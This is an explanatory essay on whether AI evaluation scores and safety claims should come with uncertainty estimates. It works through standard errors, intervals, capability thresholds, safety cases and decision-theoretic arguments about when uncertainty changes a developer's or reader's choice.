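# Whether AI evaluation scores and safety claims should come with uncertainty estimates

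## What an uncertainty estimate adds to a score

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the system a set of items, such as exam questions, programming problems or longer tasks, then grades each response and averages the grades into a score. Usually the score is the share of items the system got right. Researchers use scores to compare models, buyers use them to choose one, and developers and regulators use them to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

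Any score can be wrong by some amount. A different set of similar test items would have produced a slightly different score, and a grading fault could shift it further. An uncertainty estimate quantifies how far a result may lie from the true value. Some people think a score is incomplete without one, while others think evaluators need to provide one only where it could change what somebody does. They also disagree about safety claims, such as the claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack.

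### The true value behind a score

In AI research, "accuracy" usually means the share of correct answers, but in measurement science it means how closely a measured value agrees with the true value. The vocabulary entry *measurement accuracy* from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which seven international organisations set up to maintain the common guides to measurement, gives this second definition and adds that accuracy in this sense has no numerical value. If a model solves 62% of the tasks in a test, and would solve 62% of all tasks of that kind, the measurement is accurate even though the model fails more than a third of the time. "Score" is a clearer name for the share of correct answers because it avoids confusion between the two meanings.

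In February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offered two definitions of the true value. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's expected performance on exactly the items in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items. An estimate of benchmark accuracy has to allow for a model that answers the same item differently on different runs. An estimate of generalized accuracy must also allow for chance in which items were included in the test, so its uncertainty is larger. For dangerous abilities, generalized accuracy is normally the one that matters, because the concern extends beyond the few hundred tasks in a test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics from the AI developer Anthropic, also treats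 the items in a test as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of possible items.

### Random and systematic error

Some of the error in a score is random, which JCGM defines as varying unpredictably across repeated measurements. A different sample of test items would be a little easier or harder, and a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. These errors tend to cancel out as the number of items grows.

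JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant across repetitions or varies predictably, whether or not its causes are known. Suppose a faulty grading program passes three responses in every 100 that it should fail. The score is then three points too high, and it would still be three points too high on a test ten times as long. Test questions that leaked into a model's training data also inflate its score, and a test that gives the model too little time or too few tools understates what it can do. Collecting more data with the same flawed procedure won't remove a systematic error, but an evaluator who knows its cause and size can correct for it.

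JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) warns against confusing error with uncertainty. Error is the difference between the result and the true value, and nobody can know it exactly. Uncertainty describes how large that difference could reasonably be.

### A worked example: 124 tasks out of 200

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 tasks that measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. The model solves 124 of them, or 62%. The developer has a rule that it must add safeguards if the model's true success rate across all tasks of this kind exceeds 65%.

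The standard error is the usual measure of random error in a score. It estimates the standard deviation that the score would have if the evaluator could draw a fresh set of 200 tasks again and again. For items with only right and wrong answers, Miller's formula takes the share right times the share wrong, divides by the number of items, and takes the square root:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points.

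The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the probability of success on another. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it to 1.7 points would take four times as many tasks, or 800.

The conventional 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from about 55% to about 69%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own 200 tasks and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It is easily mistaken for the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate.

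A credible interval does give that probability. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible true rates (the prior) and updates it using the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. The mistake makes little numerical difference in this example, because an analyst who starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about 55% to 68%, almost the same as the confidence interval. But the credible interval depends on the prior, and an analyst with good reason to expect a weak model would get a lower one.

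The score alone shows none of this. A model that solved 31 of 50 tasks would also score 62%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 75%. One that solved 1,240 of 2,000 would score 62% with an interval from about 60% to 64%. The whole interval is below 65% only in that last case. Three reports with the same score would therefore support quite different conclusions about the safeguards.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Miller gives the example of a buyer choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and trails by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but the programming test has only 164 items, and the 2,500 items of the multilingual test are 250 problems repeated in several languages. Miller calculates 95% intervals for the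 differences, and only the interval for Galleon's lead excludes zero, so Dreadnought's two leads could be noise.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares the reasoning of AI models with that of people, using 37 questions and five human participants. The best estimate put GPT-5, an OpenAI model, at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples of questions and people and for variation between runs, the researchers were 95% confident that the model was at the 86th percentile or higher. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the model's rank was known much more precisely than such small samples allow.

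### Thresholds, safety cases and yes-or-no claims

The 65% limit in the example is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a regulator requires extra safeguards. Thresholds turn a measurement into a yes-or-no claim, "the model is below the threshold", which can hide the measurement's margin of error. If the model's true rate were 66%, just over the limit, it would still solve 124 tasks or fewer in roughly one test out of eight. By the Bayesian calculation above, a developer who announces that the model is below the threshold is probably right, but has about an 18% chance of being wrong even if the test has no systematic error.

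Real thresholds are often stated in words rather than percentages, but whether a model meets one can still be uncertain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In early August 2026, as ANI reported in *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. It expanded its safety tests, tightened security and paused some internal activities. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The yes-or-no claim was the same in both months, but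 OpenAI became more confident in it, and the company had already acted when it could not rule the claim out.

A claim of this kind may also form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already rely on safety cases. For AI they are still largely an ambition, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as a goal to build towards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes among their components objectives for the system, arguments that it meets them, and evidence for those arguments. One type of argument in *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is natural evidence for this.

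The claim is then uncertain because the score is, and also for reasons the standard error leaves out. The 200 tasks may be easier or harder than real attacks, or the model might have done better with more time. An assessor weighs all this to reach a confidence in the claim, meaning the probability that it is true. In the example, the random error alone would put that probability at about 82%, and the assessor's view of the test itself could change it substantially.

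### Three positions on reporting

The always-report view is that a result without an uncertainty estimate is unfinished, whoever uses it. NIST puts this most plainly in its policy for its own laboratories, which treats a result as "complete only when accompanied by" a figure for its uncertainty. On this view, readers need the estimate to judge how reliable a result is and to compare it with others, and they usually cannot reconstruct it. Many writers on AI evaluation agree. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath every score, and Bowyer and colleagues "take it as read" that evaluations of language models should come with error bars. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, supplies intervals because without them users cannot tell real differences in the rankings from apparent ones. Current practice falls far short of this standard. *How to Run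 Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

On the decision-dependent view, measurement serves action, so an evaluator owes an uncertainty estimate only where it could change what someone does. Estimates can take repeated runs, an analyst's time and, for a safety claim, long expert argument, and they can take the reader's attention from things the reader may need more. Suppose that the threshold in the example were 90% instead of 65%. A score of 62% on 200 tasks would be too far below it for any plausible random error to change the decision, and the evaluator's effort would be better spent checking whether the tasks were the right ones. With the threshold at 65%, the evaluator does owe an estimate on this view, and perhaps a more careful one than a routine error bar. JCGM's *Guide to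 the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) partly agrees with this view. It describes measurement as a support for decisions and asks for a balance between effort and outcome, but it also calls for a statement of credibility for every measured value.

An intermediate view is that the evaluator should always estimate the uncertainty but need publish the estimate only where it is relevant to readers. Without a rough estimate, it is hard to know whether the score is close enough to a threshold for the error to matter. With a threshold of 90%, the developer in the example would calculate the 3.4 points, keep the figure on file and publish only the 62%. With a threshold of 65%, it would publish the interval as well. Someone who holds the always-report view would object to the missing interval in the 90% case, while someone who holds the decision-dependent view would ask why the developer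 had to calculate it at all.

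## Deciding whether the uncertainty could change a decision

To apply the decision-dependent view, an evaluator has to work out when an uncertainty estimate could change what somebody does. The standard method in decision theory is to list the available actions, value the result of each action in each possible state of the world, weight those values by probability, and pick the action with the highest average. The same calculation gives the value of a piece of information before anyone collects it, and that value is often zero.

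### The value of information

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method for business problems in which a manager can take a sample before deciding. They had defined the value of perfect information and the value of sample information before Ronald Howard of Stanford, whom Probability Management credits in *The Value of Information in War* with inventing information value theory in 1966.

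The value of information is the average result of the best decision made with it, minus the average result of the best decision made without it. *How to Measure Anything*, an online summary of a book by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, gives the example of an advertising campaign that would earn $40 million if it worked and lose $5 million if it failed. Experts put the chance of failure at 40%. The company should run the campaign, because the expected loss from wrongly running it is $2 million (40% of $5 million), while the expected loss from wrongly rejecting it is $24 million (60% of $40 million). A perfect forecast would be worth $2 million on average, because it would stop the campaign in the 40% of cases where it was going to fail. A market survey that could never produce a result bad enough to stop the campaign would be worth nothing, however precise.

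Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* describes a real case in which satellite data on toxic algae led the managers of a lake to close it seven days earlier than they otherwise would have. As a result, 400 fewer people had symptoms of illness. Those avoided illnesses are the value of the data. If the managers would have closed the lake on the same day without the data, its value would have been zero.

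Hubbard turned this into a rule for choosing what to measure. "A defined decision should always be the objective of measurement," he and Douglas Samuelson wrote in *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (Analytics, 2014). He had calculated the information value of every uncertain quantity in about 20 large IT investments, each with 40 to 80 such quantities, and for the great majority it was zero. His clients had spent most of their measuring effort on quantities with little or no information value, and had often never measured the ones that mattered. One client, a British insurer, employed three or four people full-time to count "function points", a measure of software complexity, to predict how much work each project would take. On average, their estimates were no more accurate than the project managers' first guesses. This evidence all comes from Hubbard's own clients, who may have been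 worse than most at choosing what to measure. But an AI evaluator can easily make the same mistake, for instance by writing 600 extra tasks to halve a standard error when nobody has checked whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about nuclear waste in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*. Switzerland had three candidate sites for an underground repository, and geologists estimated the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Straub and colleagues recommend concentrating further analysis on the uncertain factors that could change which site is best, even if other factors could shift the probability more. They also write that analysts should communicate uncertainties "when they are relevant", which is close to the decision-dependent view.

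### When the average is enough

Uncertainty can be irrelevant even when the score is close to the decision threshold. In some problems the best action depends only on the mean of the unknown quantity, so a wide spread around that mean leads to the same choice as a narrow one. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the decision maker can act as if the quantity were certain to equal its mean.

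When payoffs are linear in an unknown quantity, the best decision depends only on that quantity's mean. Suppose each percentage point of a model's true success rate causes one unit of harm, and safeguards that prevent all of it cost 65 units. If the true rate is certainly 62%, the harm is 62 units and the safeguards aren't worth their cost. If the true rate is equally likely to be 52% or 72%, the harm still averages 62 units, so the decision is the same. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that choosing an action becomes "completely trivial" with such payoffs, and they were convinced that linearity holds, exactly or nearly, in a very large number of practical problems.

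Certainty equivalence also holds when the loss is the square of the error. Suppose a developer sizes its security team to match the model's true success rate, and a mismatch costs the square of the gap in percentage points. If the developer plans for a rate of *a*, and its best estimate of the true rate is 62%, then

expected loss = (*a* − 62)² + variance of the true rate.

The developer's choice of *a* cannot change the variance, so the developer should plan for 62%. The variance is about 11.8 with 200 tasks and about 2.9 with 800. The developer would be better off with 800 tasks, but it would still plan for 62%.

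Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) extended this result to decisions made over several periods. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* showed that, under certain conditions, a policy maker can choose the best first step by replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (2004), give the conditions as a quadratic objective, a system that evolves linearly, and normally distributed shocks. Under these conditions, uncertainty makes the policy maker worse off but doesn't change what they should do.

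Even here, sample size can matter, because the decision depends on the mean of the decision maker's beliefs after seeing the results, which may differ from the score. Suppose earlier models of the same kind lead an analyst to expect a success rate of 80%, and the analyst gives that expectation the weight of 100 tasks. After 124 successes in 200 tasks, a score of 62%, the analyst's mean is (80 + 124) / 300, or 68%. After 496 successes in 800 tasks, also a score of 62%, it is (80 + 496) / 900, or 64%. With the linear payoffs above, the safeguards are worth their cost in the first case but not in the second. An analyst with prior evidence therefore needs to know at least how many tasks a score is based on.

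Certainty equivalence fails when costs jump or change slope at a threshold. Straub and colleagues compare three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Damage begins only when the load on a system exceeds its capacity. If every quantity equals its mean, the load stays below the capacity of even the weakest system, so the cheapest looks best. Once the analyst allows for variation, expected damage adds 5.3 million to the cheapest system's cost, for a total of 18.3 million. The middle system has the lowest expected total, at 15.8 million, so someone who used only the averages would choose a system that costs about 2.5 million more in expectation.

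The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) prove that if the cost is the distance between the action and the outcome, acting on the mean has an expected cost at most three times that of the best action. The ratio can come close to three. Suppose a quantity is −1 with a probability of 99% and +99 with a probability of 1%, so that its mean is zero, and the only available actions are −1 and +1. Both actions are equally far from the mean, so acting on the mean could lead to either one, but the expected cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

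Hansen and Sargent consider a further complication, in which a decision maker suspects that the statistical model behind the estimate is slightly wrong and wants a decision that works tolerably well if it is. The decision maker can still use the two-step method, plugging a forecast into the same formula, but deliberately makes the forecast pessimistic. The amount of uncertainty now affects the action as well as the expected result. Similarly, an AI developer might suspect that its tests understate what an AI model can do, and plan for a success rate above the measured one.

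### What ignoring the uncertainty costs

For the developer with 124 successes in 200 tasks, the loss from a decision changes abruptly when the true success rate crosses the 65% limit. Suppose the loss is 20 units if the true rate is above 65% and the developer applies no safeguards, and 1 unit if the true rate is below 65% and the developer applies needless safeguards. The two correct decisions carry no loss.

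The developer starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, and approximates its belief after the test with a normal distribution centred on 62% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The limit is 0.87 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the true rate exceeds it is about 0.19. (The exact calculation gives 0.18.) Writing *p* for this probability, skipping the safeguards has an expected cost of 20*p*, and applying them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

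20*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

Since 0.19 is well above 0.048, the developer should apply them, even though the model is probably below the limit. If the same 62% had come from 800 tasks, the standard error would be 1.7 points, *p* would be about 0.04, and the developer should not apply them.

Two quantities can help a developer decide whether to account for this uncertainty and whether to test further. The expected value of including uncertainty is the average gain from taking the uncertainty into account rather than acting as if the best estimate were exactly right. Max Henrion introduced this measure in his 1982 doctoral thesis. The expected value of perfect information is the further gain from learning the true value before deciding, so it is the most that any further testing could be worth.

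Henrion usually illustrates this with the drive to an airport, including in Analytica's *The value of knowing how little you know* (2021). In one version, a traveller's best guesses for the trip add up to 100 minutes, and missing the flight is equivalent to losing about 400 minutes. A traveller who leaves 100 minutes before departure misses the plane about half the time and has an expected loss of 314 minutes. Allowing for the uncertainty means leaving 140 minutes before departure, which reduces the expected loss to 151 minutes. This saves an expected 163 minutes, although the traveller learns nothing new about the traffic.

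In the AI example, a developer who ignores the uncertainty compares 62% with 65% and skips the safeguards, regardless of the number of tasks.

| | 62% on 200 tasks | 62% on 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the true rate exceeds 65% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Expected cost without safeguards | 3.8 | 0.80 |
| Expected cost with safeguards | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Better choice | safeguards | no safeguards |
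| Expected value of including uncertainty | 3.0 | 0 |
| Expected value of perfect information | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With 200 tasks, a developer who ignores the uncertainty has an expected loss of 3.8, compared with 0.81 for the better choice. Including the uncertainty therefore saves 3.0, three times the loss from needless safeguards. With 800 tasks it saves nothing, because the developer would skip the safeguards either way. Perfect information is worth about the same in both cases, so a developer could still have good reason to run more tests even when an error bar on its existing score wouldn't change its decision.

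The answer depends heavily on how bad each mistake would be. If the two are equally bad, safeguards are the better choice only when *p* is above one half. With a symmetrical distribution centred on the score, that happens only when the score itself is above 65%, so the developer could ignore the error bar for both sample sizes. With a score of 62% on 200 tasks, safeguards become the better choice once a missed danger is more than about 4 times as bad as needless safeguards. With the same score on 800 tasks, the ratio has to be above about 24. Between those two ratios, the decision depends on the sample size. A developer can often say whether its own ratio is nearer 2, 20 or 200, but it can't do this for readers whose aims it doesn't know.

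A conventional 95% interval is a poor substitute for this calculation. For a score of 62% on 800 tasks, the interval extends to 65.4%, so a cautious developer might apply safeguards because it includes the 65% limit. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit amounts to treating a missed danger as 39 times as bad as needless safeguards, and few people who apply that test have chosen that ratio. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians regarded 5% and 95% with the kind of "superstitious awe" that most people keep for the number 13. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards whenever the score plus 1.67 standard errors exceeds 65%. Measurement scientists call this kind of margin a guard band. The sum is 67.7% for 200 tasks and 64.9% for 800, so the developer should apply safeguards only in the 200-task case.

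### Uncertainty about a probability

Once the developer has calculated that *p* is 0.19, someone may ask how sure it is of that figure. In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) argue that describing uncertainty about a probability often has zero value of information, meaning that it makes no difference to the decision. They are responding to official guidance in fields from terrorism to public health, which urges risk analysts to quantify their uncertainty about the important inputs to an analysis, including probabilities.

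Suppose one assessor is sure that the probability of a missed danger is 0.19. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.36, which also averages 0.19. For the first assessor, skipping the safeguards has an expected loss of 20 × 0.19, or 3.8. For the second, it is the average of 0.4 and 7.2, which is also 3.8. Both should apply the safeguards. Their expected losses match because expected loss is linear in the probability, which is another example of certainty equivalence.

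Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987) gives the example of a coin made in a gambler's basement. The coin may favour heads or tails, but someone who has to bet on the next toss without knowing which should treat it as fair. The same reasoning applies to safety claims, because an assessor's confidence in a claim is a probability. For a single decision made today, the assessor's best estimate is enough, and a range around it adds nothing.

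This reasoning applies less widely to scores. A score also estimates a probability, that of the model solving a randomly chosen task, but the cost of a decision may not be linear in that probability. It isn't linear under the developer's 65% limit, or when attempts are repeated. If a model has exactly a 5% chance of succeeding at each attack, independently of the others, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. Now suppose its success rate is either zero or 10%, with equal probability. Its chance of success on a single attempt is still 5%, but its chance of at least one success in 20 falls to 44%, because there is a 50% chance that it cannot succeed at all. A defender who expects one attack can therefore use the 5% alone, but one who expects 20, and for whom the first success does all the damage, also needs to know how uncertain the 5% is.

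Cox and colleagues limit their argument to cases where "final actions must be taken based on information available now". If the developer can test further before deciding, the second assessor's doubt becomes useful. Suppose a further test would reveal whether the true probability is 0.02 or 0.36. At 0.02 the assessor would skip the safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.4. At 0.36 the assessor would apply them, at an expected cost of 0.64. The average cost is 0.52, compared with 0.81 for deciding now, so the test is worth 0.29 units. The test is worth nothing to the first assessor, who is sure the probability is 0.19.

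Pearl discusses a similar medical case from David Spiegelhalter. A patient referred to a specialist may have a 10% chance of stomach cancer because that is the rate among patients at the clinic. The specialist may reasonably put off any decision until the patient has answered many more questions, since the answers could change that probability. If it is still 10% afterwards, the specialist may reasonably order an endoscopy, because no further questions would change it much.

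Like the specialist before the questions, the developer with 200 tasks may benefit from gathering more information before deciding. Suppose it could run 600 more tasks while keeping the model out of use. The combined score on all 800 tasks could be above or below 62%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the score were below about 62.1%, which is slightly more likely than not, the developer could drop the safeguards. Averaged over all possible results, the extra tasks would reduce the loss by about 0.43 units, more than half the reduction from perfect information. The developer should run them if the combined loss from testing and delay is smaller than that. Otherwise, it should apply the safeguards now.

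AI developers usually have several such options. They can run more tasks, postpone a release or start with a small group of users. OpenAI had already done something like this with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security and kept testing. Cox and colleagues' argument is therefore sound for decisions that nobody can postpone or revise, but few decisions about releasing a model are like that.

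### Whether the rule is circular

The decision-dependent view has an obvious difficulty. To calculate the expected value of including uncertainty, the developer needed a probability distribution for the true rate, which is already an estimate of the uncertainty. An evaluator without such a distribution cannot calculate whether the estimate would be worth making. A defender of the always-report view can conclude that nobody can call the uncertainty irrelevant without at least a rough estimate of it.

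Hubbard's own procedure is largely consistent with this point. According to *How to Measure Anything*, the second of its five steps is to state a range for every uncertain quantity in the decision, wide enough to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The analyst calculates which quantities are worth measuring further only in the third step. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend formal analysis only where the decision maker believes it will be worthwhile, and accept that informal judgment will often leave just one sensible option. But that belief is itself a judgment about how large the uncertainty is. Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, note that admitting the limits of one's knowledge is easier than keeping them in mind while making practical decisions. Someone who sets the uncertainty aside by instinct may therefore have forgotten about it.

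The best reply to this objection is that the evaluator does need a rough estimate, but a crude bound is often enough, and it takes one line of arithmetic and no extra runs. For independent items marked right or wrong, the standard error can never exceed 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of items. For 200 tasks that is 3.5 points. If the limit were 90%, a score of 62% would be at least 7.9 standard errors below it. If the tasks were really 20 problems in ten versions each, and the model always solved all ten versions or none, the bound would rise to 11 points. The score would still be 2.5 standard errors below the limit, which leaves a probability of less than 0.01 that the true rate exceeds it. That is low enough to skip the safeguards even at a cost ratio of 20 to 1.

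An evaluator can also calculate how large an error would reverse the decision. With a limit of 90% and equal costs, the test would have to understate the model's ability by 28 points. With a limit of 65%, costs of 20 to 1 and 200 tasks, the developer should apply safeguards unless the test overstates the model's ability by about 2.7 points. With 800 tasks and the same limit and costs, the developer should skip the safeguards, but understating the model's ability by only about 0.14 points would reverse that decision, and a few wrongly graded responses could cause an error of that size. The larger test reduced the random error, but the resulting decision depends almost entirely on there being no systematic error.

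A formula based on the number of tasks can't bound systematic error, so evaluators have to use judgment to set a crude bound. People tend to make such bounds too narrow. Hubbard and Samuelson report that before training, people who say they are 90% certain may be right less than 60% of the time. About 80% of the people Hubbard's firm trained learned in roughly half a day to state their uncertainty almost perfectly. An evaluator who relies on a crude bound should therefore make it wider than feels necessary, and should estimate the uncertainty properly if any error within it would change the decision.

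## Reporting to readers whose decisions are unknown

A developer can work out whether uncertainty matters to its own decision, because it knows its limit and how bad each kind of error would be. Once it publishes a result, other people use it for decisions the developer knows nothing about. Suppose four organisations read that a new model solved 62% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and each must decide whether to strengthen its defences before the model's release. Each has its own limit, the true success rate above which stronger defences would be worthwhile, and its own cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed danger would be than needless defences. The reasoning in the previous section implies that an organisation with a cost ratio of *r* should strengthen its defences if the probability that the true rate exceeds its limit is above 1/(1 + *r*). The last two columns of the table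 give each organisation's better choice, with that probability in brackets.

| Reader | Limit | Cost ratio | Acts above | 62% on 200 tasks | 62% on 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University research group | 65% | 2 | 0.33 | don't act (0.19) | don't act (0.04) |
| Bank | 65% | 20 | 0.048 | act (0.19) | don't act (0.04) |
| Electricity grid operator | 65% | 100 | 0.010 | act (0.19) | act (0.04) |
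| Hospital | 70% | 200 | 0.005 | act (0.010) | don't act (below 0.001) |

The bank and the hospital can't choose well from the 62% alone, because their better choice depends on the number of tasks. If the developer writes only that the model is "below the 65% threshold", and the readers take this as a fact, none of them will act. If the test had 200 tasks, that is the wrong choice for three of the four. The developer can't ask its readers what they need, since it doesn't know who most of them are, and some will find the report years later. The best argument for the always-report view is that an author who doesn't know which decisions a result will inform can't rule out that the uncertainty matters to one of them.

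### Who judges that the evidence is strong enough

Philosophers of science argued about the same problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore have judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked this.

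A laboratory that writes "below the threshold" after 124 successes in 200 tasks has accepted a hypothesis with a probability of about 0.81. That makes sense only if wrongly reporting "below" is less than about four times as bad as wrongly reporting "above". Probably nobody at the laboratory chose that ratio, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the laboratory.

Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgments and should make them openly. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of his reasoning but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. How serious a mistake is depends on what people do with a hypothesis, and the hypothesis itself doesn't determine that. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus may be high enough for a veterinarian to inoculate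 a pet monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child. Neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would serve both of them, but if the scientist gives them the probability, each can make their own decision.

On Jeffrey's advice, the laboratory would replace "below the threshold" with "we put the probability that the model is below the threshold at about 0.81". The research group could then ignore the risk while the bank acts on it. Jeffrey rejected the alternative of adopting the most cautious reader's standard, because the choice would then be wrong for everyone less cautious. If the laboratory declared a model below the threshold only when the grid operator, its most cautious reader, would agree, and the research group therefore strengthened its defences, the group's expected loss would be 0.81 units, compared with 0.38 for doing nothing.

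Rudner anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who states that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so still has to make the ethical judgment. The example contains a judgment of this kind. Whoever reported a 0.19 probability that the true rate exceeds 65% decided that the 200 tasks were close enough to independent for the calculation. If they are 20 problems in ten versions each, as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 11 points and the probability rises to 0.39.

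Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This is hard to do in practice, since a report has to contain some number, and he admitted that Rudner's point might be fatal to his own view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a stronger version of Rudner's rejoinder, based on the difference between private and public decisions. An analyst can privately hold a vague opinion about how independent the tasks are, but publishing a single figure for policy makers has consequences.

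Rudner was right that an author who publishes a probability still has to make judgments, but publishing it reduces the damage those judgments can do. The flat claim misled three of the four readers. If the tasks come in groups of ten and the laboratory wrongly publishes 0.19, only the research group makes the wrong choice, because its cutoff of 0.33 lies between 0.19 and the correct figure of 0.39. Readers can also question an assumption of independence if the laboratory states it, which they can't do if they are told only "below the threshold".

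### Decisions and conclusions in statistics

Statisticians disagreed over whether an inference is a guide to action. *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) gives the usual example of an inference that clearly is, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample from a batch to decide whether to sell the batch. In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had treated hypothesis tests as rules for acting that keep the rates of two kinds of mistake low. Neyman called this "inductive behavior". Abraham Wald later called it "statistical decisions" and assigned an explicit loss to each mistake.

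In 1955 Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of significance tests, objected to treating tests used in scientific research as "some kind of acceptance procedure". He said this rested on several misapprehensions, in a summary reproduced in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018). He thought mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences were especially likely to make this mistake. According to *Neyman's statistical philosophy*, he and Neyman both saw this difference as the heart of their lifelong dispute. The *Error Statistics* post warns that the exchange makes their methods look less compatible than they are.

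Fisher particularly disliked the idea of an "error of the second kind", which means failing to detect an effect that exists. He argued that nobody can calculate its frequency from the hypothesis under test alone. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed and replied that a scientist must therefore also specify the alternatives. He added that Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had been making decisions without admitting it. In the 1930s they had recommended field trials of several fertilisers at once, with each combination on at most three plots. If a test found no significant interaction between two fertilisers, the experimenter was to proceed as though there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three plots this could give entirely misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested.

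AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Suppose a laboratory reports a model as below a 65% limit unless its score is significantly higher than 65% at the conventional 5% level. With 200 tasks, the model has to solve at least 142, or 71%, before the laboratory reports it as above the limit. A model with a true success rate of 70% would be reported as below the limit in nearly six tests out of ten. Neyman argued that failing to find a danger is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have found it, and readers can't judge that if they are told only that the model is below the limit.

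Fisher's objection also has force, because a laboratory that publishes a score isn't in the position of the lamp manufacturer, who has one batch, one decision and a known cost for each mistake. In a 1955 talk, published in 1960, the statistician John Tukey tried to keep both kinds of inference. As Lakens (2022) summarises in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, a decision means choosing to "act for the present as if" something were true, which can be sensible even under great uncertainty. A conclusion is a statement that scientists add to a shared body of knowledge and keep "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". They reach it without weighing the consequences, so they have to keep error rates low. Lakens gives the example of a researcher who drops an idea after one study that had a 20% chance of missing a worthwhile effect. That may be a good decision for someone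 with plenty of other ideas, but the evidence is too weak for a conclusion.

On this distinction, the laboratory may reasonably decide to act for now as if its model were below the threshold, if the consequences it faces justify that. Publishing only "the model is below the threshold" makes the decision look like a conclusion, which other people will cite and build on. The statement has a 0.19 probability of being wrong, which is too high for a conclusion. The laboratory could run more tasks, or it could report that it proceeded on the assumption that the model was below the threshold.

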